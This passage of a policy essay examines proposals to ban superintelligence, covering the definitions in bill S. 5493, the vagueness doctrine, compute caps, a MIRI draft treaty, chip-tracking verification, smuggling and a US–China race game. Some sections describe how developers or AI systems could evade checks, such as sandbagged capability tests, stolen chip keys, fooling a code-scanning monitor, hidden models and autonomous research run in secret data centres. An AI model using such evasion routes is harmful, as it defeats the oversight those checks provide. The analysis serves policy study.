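Katalina Hernandez, a corporate lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, supports strong restrictions but argues that campaigners who define a ban by its outcome make it easy to evade. When a lawmaker asks what exactly the law should forbid, these campaigners answer that it should forbid anything that leads to extinction, and nobody can draft a law from that. The companies' lawyers, whose job is to find a way around the law, then examine whatever text results. A company can always claim that its model would not cause extinction, and no regulator could prove otherwise in advance, because nobody can test for extinction. Hernandez wants campaigners to name the thresholds and precursor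 capabilities they want prohibited.

One reply is that a slogan does not have to be as precise as a statute. Americans campaigned for a ban on "assault weapons", and the federal law of 1994 then supplied the detail, naming particular models, listing features and limiting new magazines to ten rounds. Hernandez accepts this point, but she thinks the detail made that law usable and that campaigners should have similar detail ready when officials ask.

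Another reply uses the same law to make the opposite point. Many of the listed features concerned how a gun looked, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal, so the list was precise but only loosely connected to the number of people shot. On this view, a list for AI would have the same flaw, and it would be better to persuade the leaders of the United States and China that superintelligence would kill them too. They could then issue a long list of forbidden acts, ban any unlisted route to superintelligence as well, and enforce the ban with force, as they have sometimes done to stop countries enriching uranium. Hernandez answers that such a ban would fail because companies would exploit its ambiguity. She cites, as an example of their influence, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which drafters reportedly weakened after comments from the companies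 they wanted to sign it.

One side has a treaty in mind and the other a criminal law. Two governments that both want to stop something can enforce a catch-all provision against each other without convincing a jury, and a clever reading of the text will not protect a data centre from sanctions. An American prosecutor, however, has to show that a particular person broke a particular rule. The part of S. 5493 that covers systems able to destroy humanity would suit a treaty, but it has the weakness Hernandez describes if it is used to send an engineer to prison.

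### Defining by capability

Defining AI by what it can do is useful because testers can measure many abilities, whatever method produced them. Lawmakers would still have to decide how good the system must be, at how many tasks, and compared with whom.

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. The summary of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. By 23 September the test was whether a system exceeds people in most domains or tasks. Suppose a regulator tests a model on 100 tasks, and it beats people at 40, equals them at 30 and does worse at 30. The model is probably a superintelligence under the earlier wording, because it matches or exceeds people at 70 tasks, but it is legal under the later wording, because it exceeds them at only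 40.

Neither version, as reported, specifies which humans to compare with. The best models of late 2026 may already outperform an average adult at most written tasks, but they do not outperform skilled professionals, since none of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for employees. Ganglani wrote in October that no model on the market meets the bill's definition, which is right only if the comparison is with skilled professionals. A definition based on the best humans, which is the usual meaning of superintelligence, would remove this ambiguity but would also let companies develop much more capable models before the ban applied.

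An earlier U.S. Senate bill has a narrower definition. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. Under that bill, a system counts as artificial superintelligence only if it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals in open-ended settings, at least matches people in most domains, and may be able to change its own functions in ways that could escape human control. A machine that only answered questions would fail the first condition however capable it was, whereas S. 5493 has no such requirement.

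Hawley's bill would require developers of advanced systems to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request, but it wouldn't ban superintelligence. Nobody could release an advanced system without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day. The department would advise Congress on whether any system might reach superintelligence and propose responses, which could include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill's phrases "may be able to" and "could escape" are just as uncertain as anything in S. 5493, but the uncertainty matters far less here because they only guide what officials watch for, and no prison sentence depends on them.

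A company can run capability tests only once it has a model, and by then somebody could steal it. The results also depend on effort. A model that fails a task alone may succeed with better tools or more time, so a company that wanted to pass could test half-heartedly.

### Defining by precursor trait

A law can intervene sooner by targeting precursor traits. For example, if a superintelligence would need to do AI research, the law can forbid systems that do AI research, and regulators never have to recognise a superintelligence. Each trait is also narrower than general intelligence, so an expert can devise a test for it.

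Schlangen objects that the listed traits describe AI already in use. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen argues that, by their own account, the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories have already built, because of what later systems might do.

Schlangen cites as evidence METR's estimate, published on 5 November 2026, that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI assistance. He concedes that people could dispute whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research. But the bill's wording is "automate or greatly accelerate", and he thinks "automate" covers today's models without needing to measure the speed-up.

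Whether a system has the trait depends on how much of the process it must automate. If one step is enough, a great deal of ordinary software has the trait. If the system must do the whole job, METR's doubts about Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that it does not qualify. The estimate of the speed-up is a weak basis for a criminal charge, because its range starts at 1.1 times the earlier pace, which few people would call a great acceleration. METR also measured how fast a company was moving, with all its staff and chips, while the bill concerns the capacity of a single system. Schlangen's case is stronger on hacking, because the sponsors' description of current models closely resembles the listed trait.

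The sponsors answer that they mean to cover these systems. They cited what current models can do as a reason for the bill, and according to their summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, but Roll Call reports that he also drew attention to the ban on precursor traits. If Congress intends to outlaw some existing systems, the fact that the bill does so is not an objection to it.

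Schlangen's point still applies to traits shared by systems nobody fears. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, deceived them by bluffing. Any chatbot that can write a detective story can also write a convincing lie. Even Connor Leahy, who has campaigned for a ban, told Canadian members of parliament that handling "dual-use precursors", meaning abilities with both harmless and dangerous uses, was "a very difficult regulation challenge", according to openparliament.ca. A drafter can reduce the problem by setting a threshold for each trait, such as success at breaking into a specified test network, but then has to keep adjusting it as testing improves.

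### Defining by input

A limit on inputs is the easiest to apply, because a company knows roughly how much computation it will use before it begins. The 10²⁵ operations in S. 5493 would take almost 800 years on one chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, or about a month on 10,000 such chips. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure as the threshold above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and Hawley's bill sets its threshold for advanced systems at 10²⁶.

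Sanders had already proposed limiting a different input. In March 2026 he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. According to the bill's *Section by Section* summary (2026), the moratorium would apply to data centres of more than 20 megawatts. An official can check that threshold with an electricity meter, without knowing anything about AI.

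But operations and megawatts don't directly measure danger. A model that forecasts the weather might take 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and threaten nobody. Harrow could stop at 9 × 10²⁴, just below the limit, and then spend months training its model to break into suppliers' computers, so the law would also have to specify whether later training counts towards the total. A fixed limit would also allow more dangerous models over time, because better methods produce the same ability with less computation. Input limits therefore work best as a trigger for closer inspection or as a temporary measure, as in S. 5493.

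### The rule against vague crimes

American courts refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague, because it denies people due process. The law must let ordinary people know what it forbids and give police, prosecutors and juries enough guidance to keep them from enforcing it arbitrarily.

A leading case is Johnson v. United States (2015). A federal law lengthened the sentences of certain offenders with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, and one clause defined violent felonies to include any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The government argued that Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun qualified. To apply the clause, judges had to imagine the typical version of that crime, estimate how risky it was and decide how much risk was enough. The Supreme Court had tried to interpret the clause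 in four earlier cases, but in Johnson it struck the clause down as too vague. It also rejected the argument that a law is clear enough if some conduct plainly falls within it.

The phrase "could lead to" in S. 5493 raises similar problems. There is no agreed way to estimate whether a trait could lead to superintelligence, and the phrase does not indicate how likely this must be. If the six traits are only examples, a prosecutor might propose a seventh, such as a long memory, that an engineer had no warning would count.

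A prosecutor could reasonably reply that the Court in Johnson objected to judging an imagined crime and did not question the many laws that ask a jury to judge the risk in what a defendant really did. Under S. 5493, the jury would judge a real system. Courts also tolerate more vagueness when a law punishes only people with a guilty state of mind, such as recklessness. A charge based on a listed trait would have a fair chance of surviving, especially for hacking or weapons design, but a charge based on "could lead to" alone would probably fail. Congress could avoid much of the problem by making the list exhaustive and having the new department publish a test for each trait. The limit of 10²⁵ operations may have other faults, but it raises hardly any doubt about notice.

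### Three systems under the bill

| System | Is it a superintelligence? | Does it have a listed trait? | Does the pause apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | Probably not | No |
| Commercial coding agent | Depends which humans it must exceed | Probably | Probably |
| Automated AI research system | Not necessarily | Yes | Depends on the model inside |

Chess is only one domain, and the bill's first definition requires most domains. The engine cannot hack, design weapons or do AI research, and training one takes far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The trait it comes closest to having is modifying its own functions. Some engines learned by playing millions of games against themselves and adjusting their own parameters after each batch, which a very literal reader could call self-modification. A prosecutor could also argue that learning through self-play "could lead to" superintelligence.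 No sensible prosecutor would bring the case, but the vagueness rule is supposed to spare engineers from having to rely on a prosecutor's good sense.

Thousands of companies rent coding agents to write software, and the ban would probably cover such an agent for two reasons. Software engineers at AI laboratories use these agents to build the next models, so the agent at least speeds up AI research, and an agent good at finding faults in code is usually good at exploiting them. Training the agent to refuse both kinds of request may not take it outside the ban, because it would still have the capacity and users sometimes find ways around refusals. A hospital that rents the agent over the internet probably does not possess it, since the model stays on the vendor's servers, but the hospital might be deploying it. A hobbyist who has downloaded an open-weight model with the same abilities plainly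 does possess it.

The third system takes a research goal, designs and runs experiments, and trains an improved successor, with nobody approving the steps. It has the first trait however that trait is interpreted. It may not be a superintelligence, because it could be bad at everything except AI research, and if its makers built it from a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train, the pause would not apply either. Only the precursor rule reliably covers the system that worries the sponsors most, and that rule probably also makes a widely sold product illegal. A ban drawn this way would begin by withdrawing software that customers already use, rather than by preventing a new system from being developed.

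### A ban on recursive self-improvement alone

Casar has since suggested a smaller measure. The day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" on RSI for the next Congress and thought it might attract some Republicans. According to Schlangen, when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. Casar also said the ban should last "until we have better control on the situation", which would make it a moratorium.

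A bill covering only self-improvement would leave poker programs and detective stories alone, but its drafters would still have to decide where self-improvement begins. Ganglani points out that it comes in degrees, and counts automated hyperparameter search, which engineers have used for years, as a weak form of it. In such a search, a program tries many settings for training a model and keeps the best.

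If the drafters forbid AI from speeding up AI research beyond some rate, they need a reliable way to measure that rate, and METR's range shows that they are far from having one. They could instead forbid AI research that no person supervises. This rule would fit what people usually mean by recursive self-improvement and leave AI assistants legal, but a company could comply by paying one engineer to click "approve" several hundred times a day. To prevent that, the law would have to require a person to understand each important decision, such as which model to train next, and to have time to refuse it. An inspector would then need the company's records of who decided what, because the chips would look much the same whether a person or a machine had planned the experiments.

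## Whether forbidden development can be detected

A clear definition helps only if the authorities can find the people who break the law. The lawyer Matthew Scherer explained in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) why this might be harder for AI than for earlier dangers. A nuclear reactor or a chemical works needs costly buildings and a daily workforce on site, so regulators could usually tell who was creating a risk and where. AI research needs little visible infrastructure. The people doing it can live in different countries without a common employer, and they can build on components that others wrote years earlier for different purposes.

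Scherer thought that someone could contribute to an AI project from a garage, a dorm room or a railway station. He gave the example of scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code that volunteers maintain online. By April 2015 they had changed it more than 18,000 times. On one day that month, nine people in at least four countries made nineteen changes, and some did not say where they lived. Scherer also thought that a company could move its research abroad if the rules at home became too strict.

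He then added a qualification that has turned out to matter more than the argument. Large organisations would still have an advantage in money and staff, especially if advanced AI needed a lot of computing power. In that case, he thought, only governments and large corporations might be able to build it for many years, and regulators can easily find them.

### Why frontier training is hard to hide

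Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which do huge numbers of multiplications at once and constantly exchange the results. The usual unit of comparison is Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site that size has its own substation and transmission lines and gives off a lot of heat, all of which analysts can spot from satellites.

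Few companies can supply AI chips, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Nvidia designs the vast majority. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can make most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the market for the specialised memory that AI chips use. China has begun to develop its own supply chain, but copying the existing one in secret would be hard.

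How easily the authorities could find a group of chips depends on its size. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgements about this with their estimates of how long each group would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most their proposed treaty would allow for training a model. The last column shows those times multiplied by a hundred.

| H100s in one group | How hard to find | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
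|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Becoming difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Difficult | 2 years | 200 years |

Training a model with a hundred times the permitted compute within a year would take thousands of chips, and the authorities would probably detect it. They might well miss the smaller group of chips needed to go slightly over the limit. A compute threshold therefore works best if it is set far below the level at which models become dangerous, because small violations then do little harm.

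Chips reveal much less about autonomy. If Harrow builds its hospital purchasing agent around an existing model, it needs only programmers and some rented computing time. Counting chips would not show whether a person approves the agent's orders. Scherer's description of scattered people with laptops still fits this kind of work, so the claim that no law can detect every builder is far stronger for ordinary agents than for new frontier models.

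### How the draft agreement would work

Scher and colleagues wrote the draft treaty meant to put the October 2025 statement into practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each had a veto, and a technical body would handle the daily work. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was willing to sign in 2025. The draft is still useful as a detailed account of what detection would involve.

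It starts with limits on training.

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, as further training of a model that already exists | Forbidden |

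Scher and colleagues chose to cap training compute only because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They set the cap low to leave a margin in case better methods made smaller training runs more dangerous. The cap would have made it illegal for the Chinese company DeepSeek to train its R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

To enforce the caps, governments would have to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s, put it in a declared facility and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyists would be affected. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models, but would need approval to move them. Governments would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would also follow new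 chips from the factory to a declared data centre. If inspectors could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips.

The timetable looks optimistic. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect groups of more than 10,000 H100s to be registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. They do not expect groups of about 16 to be registered until the second year, long after the deadline in their own draft.

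Registration would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to do more with the same chips. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spread training across unmonitored sites, or produce more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Governments would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for intelligence agencies to plausibly follow. But some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics of the field.

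Inspectors would be present continuously at declared data centres. A government that suspected a secret one could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours if the council approved. Approval must be unanimous, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. The host would also have a say in choosing the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 challenges a year. The two main powers would therefore have to check on each other mostly with satellites, spies and informants. The draft would support this by granting asylum to whistleblowers and their families and barring countries from interfering with each other's satellites and sensors.

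A country that broke the agreement would face sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, other members could sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its registered chips first.

Scher and colleagues believe that the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they acknowledge that it could fail in several ways. Nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and a different approach to AI might need few chips. A state might also run a secret project or openly defy the agreement, and inspectors cannot stop that. Scher and colleagues also warn that governments need to act before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. After that, monitoring training would not be enough, because existing models could do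 forbidden research simply by running, and monitoring everything a model is used for is much harder. In August 2025, the researchers thought that existing models were not obviously capable of this, but METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that this may not remain true for long.

### What inspectors could establish

An earlier MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), considers how two governments that distrust each other could check that both are keeping to such limits. It recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and many smaller sites might work together as one large data centre.

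| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site and leaving cameras | Declared chips are still there | Whether there are undeclared chips elsewhere |
| Chips that report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | Where it really is, if someone has stolen its secret key |
| Repeating a sample of the declared work | The owner described that work truthfully | What the chips did in undeclared hours |
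| Measuring power use | Some unusual activity | What the activity is, if the owner is disguising it |
| Restricting the connections between groups of chips | The chips cannot efficiently join a large training run | Whether they are running a permitted model |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | The chip's memory matches the declared work | What chips without one are doing |
| Testing a finished model | The model has a particular ability | The model lacks an ability that the test failed to bring out |

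A chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals take time to travel, so a very quick answer shows that the chip is near the server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the method fails if a government can extract that key and use it somewhere else.

Inspectors can repeat declared work as part of a process similar to an audit. Suppose Harrow runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days, for a total of 720,000 chip-hours. Harrow records every job, and inspectors repeat enough of them to be confident about 700,000 hours. The remaining 20,000 hours would allow about 7 × 10²² operations, far less than the cap of 10²⁴, so Harrow cannot have exceeded it that month with those chips. But the unexplained hours from fourteen such months or data centres would add up to the cap, so inspectors need to keep a running total of them across sites and over time. They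 also need somewhere to repeat the jobs, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that two rival governments would easily agree on a data centre that both trusted with their secrets.

Restricting connections seems more promising because it prevents violations rather than only revealing them. A finished model needs to send and receive only text, whereas chips training a model together have to exchange far more data. Engineers could connect 128 chips to each other with fast cables but give the group a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer customers' questions, but it would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

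In 2024, most of the other technical methods were years from being ready. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the security features that chips would need, and thought that good versions would take another two to five years. People in the building can make up for some of this by checking things that chips cannot yet report securely. A ban that started soon would depend on inspectors, cameras and slow cables, and on governments being willing to let foreigners into their data centres.

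### Research that needs few chips

Research is harder to detect than training because much of it needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate by Peter Barnett, Scher's colleague at MIRI, that developing about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips. The draft agreement would not require anyone to register a group of chips that small, and Scher knows of no way to find all such groups.

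Confirming that an idea works requires testing it in large models. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at large scale, and some of the most valuable ones help much more at large scale than at small. An underground group limited to small experiments might collect many promising ideas without learning which ones work.

Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce a ban on research or check compliance with it. He has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for detecting secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report wrongdoing between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Such a reward might well persuade one of two hundred engineers on a secret project to report it. It would be less likely to expose a project run by three friends with eight chips,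 and a lack of reports would not prove that no secret projects existed. Scher also includes lie detectors, but scientists have not established that they work reliably, so a suspicious result would at best give investigators a reason to look more closely.

AI companies that stayed in business under a ban would be easier to watch. An AI system could examine all their code for forbidden research and alert a human inspector only when it found something, so that the company could keep its trade secrets. The inspectors would have to be sure that the system had access to all the code and that nobody had fooled it. They could also test the company's new models for unexplained improvements. Such improvements might show that forbidden work had taken place, though not what it was, and the tests would miss any model that the company kept hidden. Signed statements from employees would be cheap, but a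 determined cheat could easily get round them.

Inspectors could also limit the use of new discoveries by checking the code for every large training run and rejecting any run that used relevant methods unknown before the ban. A secret group that found a better method would then be unable to use it in a registered data centre. It would have to assemble enough chips of its own, which would make the group easier to find.

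The law would also deter people from doing the research. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. The figure also depends on the research still needing people. If AI systems could do most of the research by the time a ban began, they could both devise and run the experiments in a hidden data centre, with very few employees who might reveal it. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, and he is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban on research.

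### How a fixed cap loses its force

How long a fixed cap lasts depends on how fast better methods and data reduce the compute that a model needs. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ operations and a dangerous model would take 10²⁶, a hundred times as much. If efficiency triples every year, the model needs 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ operations after *t* years. It falls under the cap when 3ᵗ reaches 100:

*t* = ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

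Scher and colleagues used this threefold rate in 2025, and more recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. For each level of ability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and calculates how fast the compute needed fell. The median across levels is a sixteenfold improvement each year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, is about sixtyfold.

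| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Time for a hundredfold gap to close |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues' figure | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 2 years |
| 16 times | MIRI's median | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | MIRI's weighted average | 1.1 years |

None of these rates is precise. Epoch AI warns that trend lines of the kind MIRI uses often depend on a few models and sometimes give absurd results. Companies can also train models to do well on the tests researchers use to measure ability, which makes progress look faster than it is. But even the slowest rate in the table would close the gap in less than eight years.

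The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. (A base model has learned from a large body of text but has not yet been trained further to act as an assistant or agent.) Magic used roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations, about half as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, at a cost of about $500,000. That much compute is a sixth of the cap that Scher and colleagues had proposed less than a year earlier. Under their proposed agreement, Magic would have needed the inspectors' approval and could have used only listed methods, but the cap itself would not have stopped it.

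The rates in the table come from a time when the research was legal, and a ban would lower them. If effort fell to 10% of its previous level and progress slowed in proportion, the 4.2 years would become 42, and the two years at Epoch AI's rate would become 20. These figures probably overstate the ban's effect, because researchers who carried on would concentrate on the best ideas and so lose less than nine-tenths of the progress. Much of the recent gain may also have come from better training data, and Scher admits that improvements in data would be difficult even to define in a law.

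A compute cap might itself slow the gains in efficiency. In experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements grow with scale in this way, part of the measured progress came from companies training ever larger models, which a cap would prevent. The experiments were tiny compared with frontier training runs, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends.

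Regulators could also lower the cap as methods improved. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, and the council could then make the change permanent. But each reduction would require inspectors to monitor smaller groups of chips, which strengthens Hodak's objection about surveillance. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumers' computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

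Training one model across distant sites creates a similar problem. Scher and Thiergart expect improved methods to let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips train a model together, so no single site looks large enough to do it. The draft agreement counts chips as one group if fast connections link them, even in different buildings, and it bans research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. Both rules help, but inspectors would still have more sites to watch.

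### Models that already exist

No inspector can recall a model once its developer has published the parameters. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of these were open-weight. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep running these models, and their draft forbids only further training of them above 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in about ten weeks but would need two years to reach the cap on new models, so small unregistered groups of chips could exceed this limit more easily than the main one.

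People can also get more out of an old model without training it, by giving it better instructions or tools. The draft does not count this as training, although its technical body would keep testing old models in case somebody found a way to make them much more capable. A hospital that had downloaded a good open-weight model before the ban could build a purchasing agent with it afterwards, and the agent might improve for years.

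Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of a stronger one, also weakens compute limits, because a model that learns from worked answers needs much less computation. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, a 2019 model that kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT but took about 3% of the compute to train. If the same ratio held for a modern model that had taken 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a developer could make a close copy with less than 10²⁴ and stay within the cap.

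But distillation mostly spreads abilities that some model already has. The copy learns from a stronger model and usually falls a little short of it. Open-weight models have a similar limit, since people can adapt them but would struggle to make them far more capable without a lot of further training. Neither would take a developer straight from the models of 2026 to a superintelligence, but both make it hard for a ban to push abilities back below the level of the best model available when it began. For ordinary autonomous agents, that level may already be high enough that a ban on development would come largely too late, and the law would have to concentrate on deployment and use.

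### What chip smuggling shows

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether governments can track AI chips. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of the most advanced chips to China, and it has revised the rules several times since. Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that strong export controls, together with very good protection against theft, might let the United States control frontier AI through its own laws for a while, without a treaty.

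The controls have failed to prevent large-scale smuggling. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At the price they give, about $31,000 each, those chips would have cost between $3 billion and $31 billion. Even 100,000 H100s, gathered in one place, could reach the draft agreement's training cap in three hours. It is also worrying that outsiders cannot estimate the number smuggled to within a factor of ten, even though Nvidia presumably knows how many chips it has sold.

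This is better evidence about border controls than about the system in the draft agreement. American officials cannot inspect data centres in China, and a Chinese company that buys a smuggled chip has little to fear at home for helping to break American law. Under the agreement, China would have to search for those chips itself and let foreign inspectors check the results. But smuggled chips would be among the hardest to register, because the sales records would list the wrong owner. The longer smuggling continues before an agreement, the less reliable the agreement's first inventory of chips will be.

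It is harder to tell whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A gap that small, three years after the controls began, could mean that the controls achieved little, or that without them China would have drawn level or gone ahead. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which suggests that the controls had some effect.

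DeepSeek says it trained V3, its best-known success, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American rules. By its own account, then, it did not depend on smuggled chips. Chinese companies had bought large numbers of H800s before the United States stopped their export, a year after those rules came in. DeepSeek also found ways to get more out of each chip, and the shortage gave it a strong reason to look for them. If a limit on chips encourages developers to train more efficiently, and nobody restricts the research, the limit contributes to progress that will eventually make it ineffective.

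## Whether rival companies and states would comply

Inspectors can work only in countries that let them in, and many people doubt that the leading AI powers ever would. They usually argue that whoever stops would lose the lead to whoever continues. Anthropic accepted this argument in a June 2026 report on recursive self-improvement. Gordon Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes the company's view that the incentive to cheat is enormous, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

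Companies and states both fear that if they stop developing autonomous AI, their rivals will continue. A government can force all the companies in its country to stop, but no authority can force both the United States and China to stop.

### The race as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help test this premise. Suppose the United States and China each choose either to restrain frontier AI or to race. The scores below are invented. Higher is better, and the American score comes first.

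| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose that if China stops, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by stopping, and that if China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. Racing is one point better either way, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop would not change the outcome, because each country would still do better by breaking it.

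These scores leave out the reason people want a ban. Suppose that if either country races, or both do, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe that costs each country 10 points, whoever caused it. Every outcome except mutual restraint then loses 10*p* points on average. If both governments put the chance at 30%, the loss is three points:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | −2, 1 |
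| **US races** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

The United States now does better by stopping if China stops (3 against 1), but still does better by racing if China races (−1 against −2). This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to stop as long as the other does. Neither country has to become more generous for this change to happen. With these scores, it happens as soon as *p* exceeds 10%, because the expected loss is then greater than the one point gained by racing.

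A frightened government still has to decide whether to believe its rival. Let *r* be the chance it gives to the rival's restraint. Racing always brings one extra point. Stopping avoids the catastrophe only if the rival stops too, so on average it saves 10*p* × *r*. Stopping is therefore the better choice when

10 × *p* × *r* > 1

| Believed chance of catastrophe | Confidence needed that the rival has stopped |
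|---|---|
| 5% | No confidence is enough |
| 12.5% | More than 80% |
| 20% | More than 50% |
| 50% | More than 20% |

The more a government fears catastrophe, the less proof it may need that its rival is complying before it stops developing autonomous AI. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% could stop on fairly weak evidence, while one that puts it at 12.5% would need good inspections.

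Inspections can prevent a race only if both governments are afraid, however. If China puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, it will race whatever inspectors report, and the United States, knowing this, will race too, however worried it is. In Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan discuss whether existential fears are overshadowing more immediate threats. A government that thinks they are still has reason to race, whatever its rival does.

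Two of the game's assumptions may make restraint look harder to achieve than it is. The first is that a race between two countries is no more dangerous than one country racing alone. If competition makes both sides careless, a country might do better to stop even if its rival carries on. With these scores, stopping is better when a two-sided race is more than ten percentage points riskier than a one-sided one. The second assumption is that the game has only one round, whereas developing AI takes years. If each side would discover cheating within weeks and start racing again, cheating would gain little, and restraint could last even with the scores in the first table.

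### The companies' appeals

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within about a week (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*) and nearly 1,400 by mid-September (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

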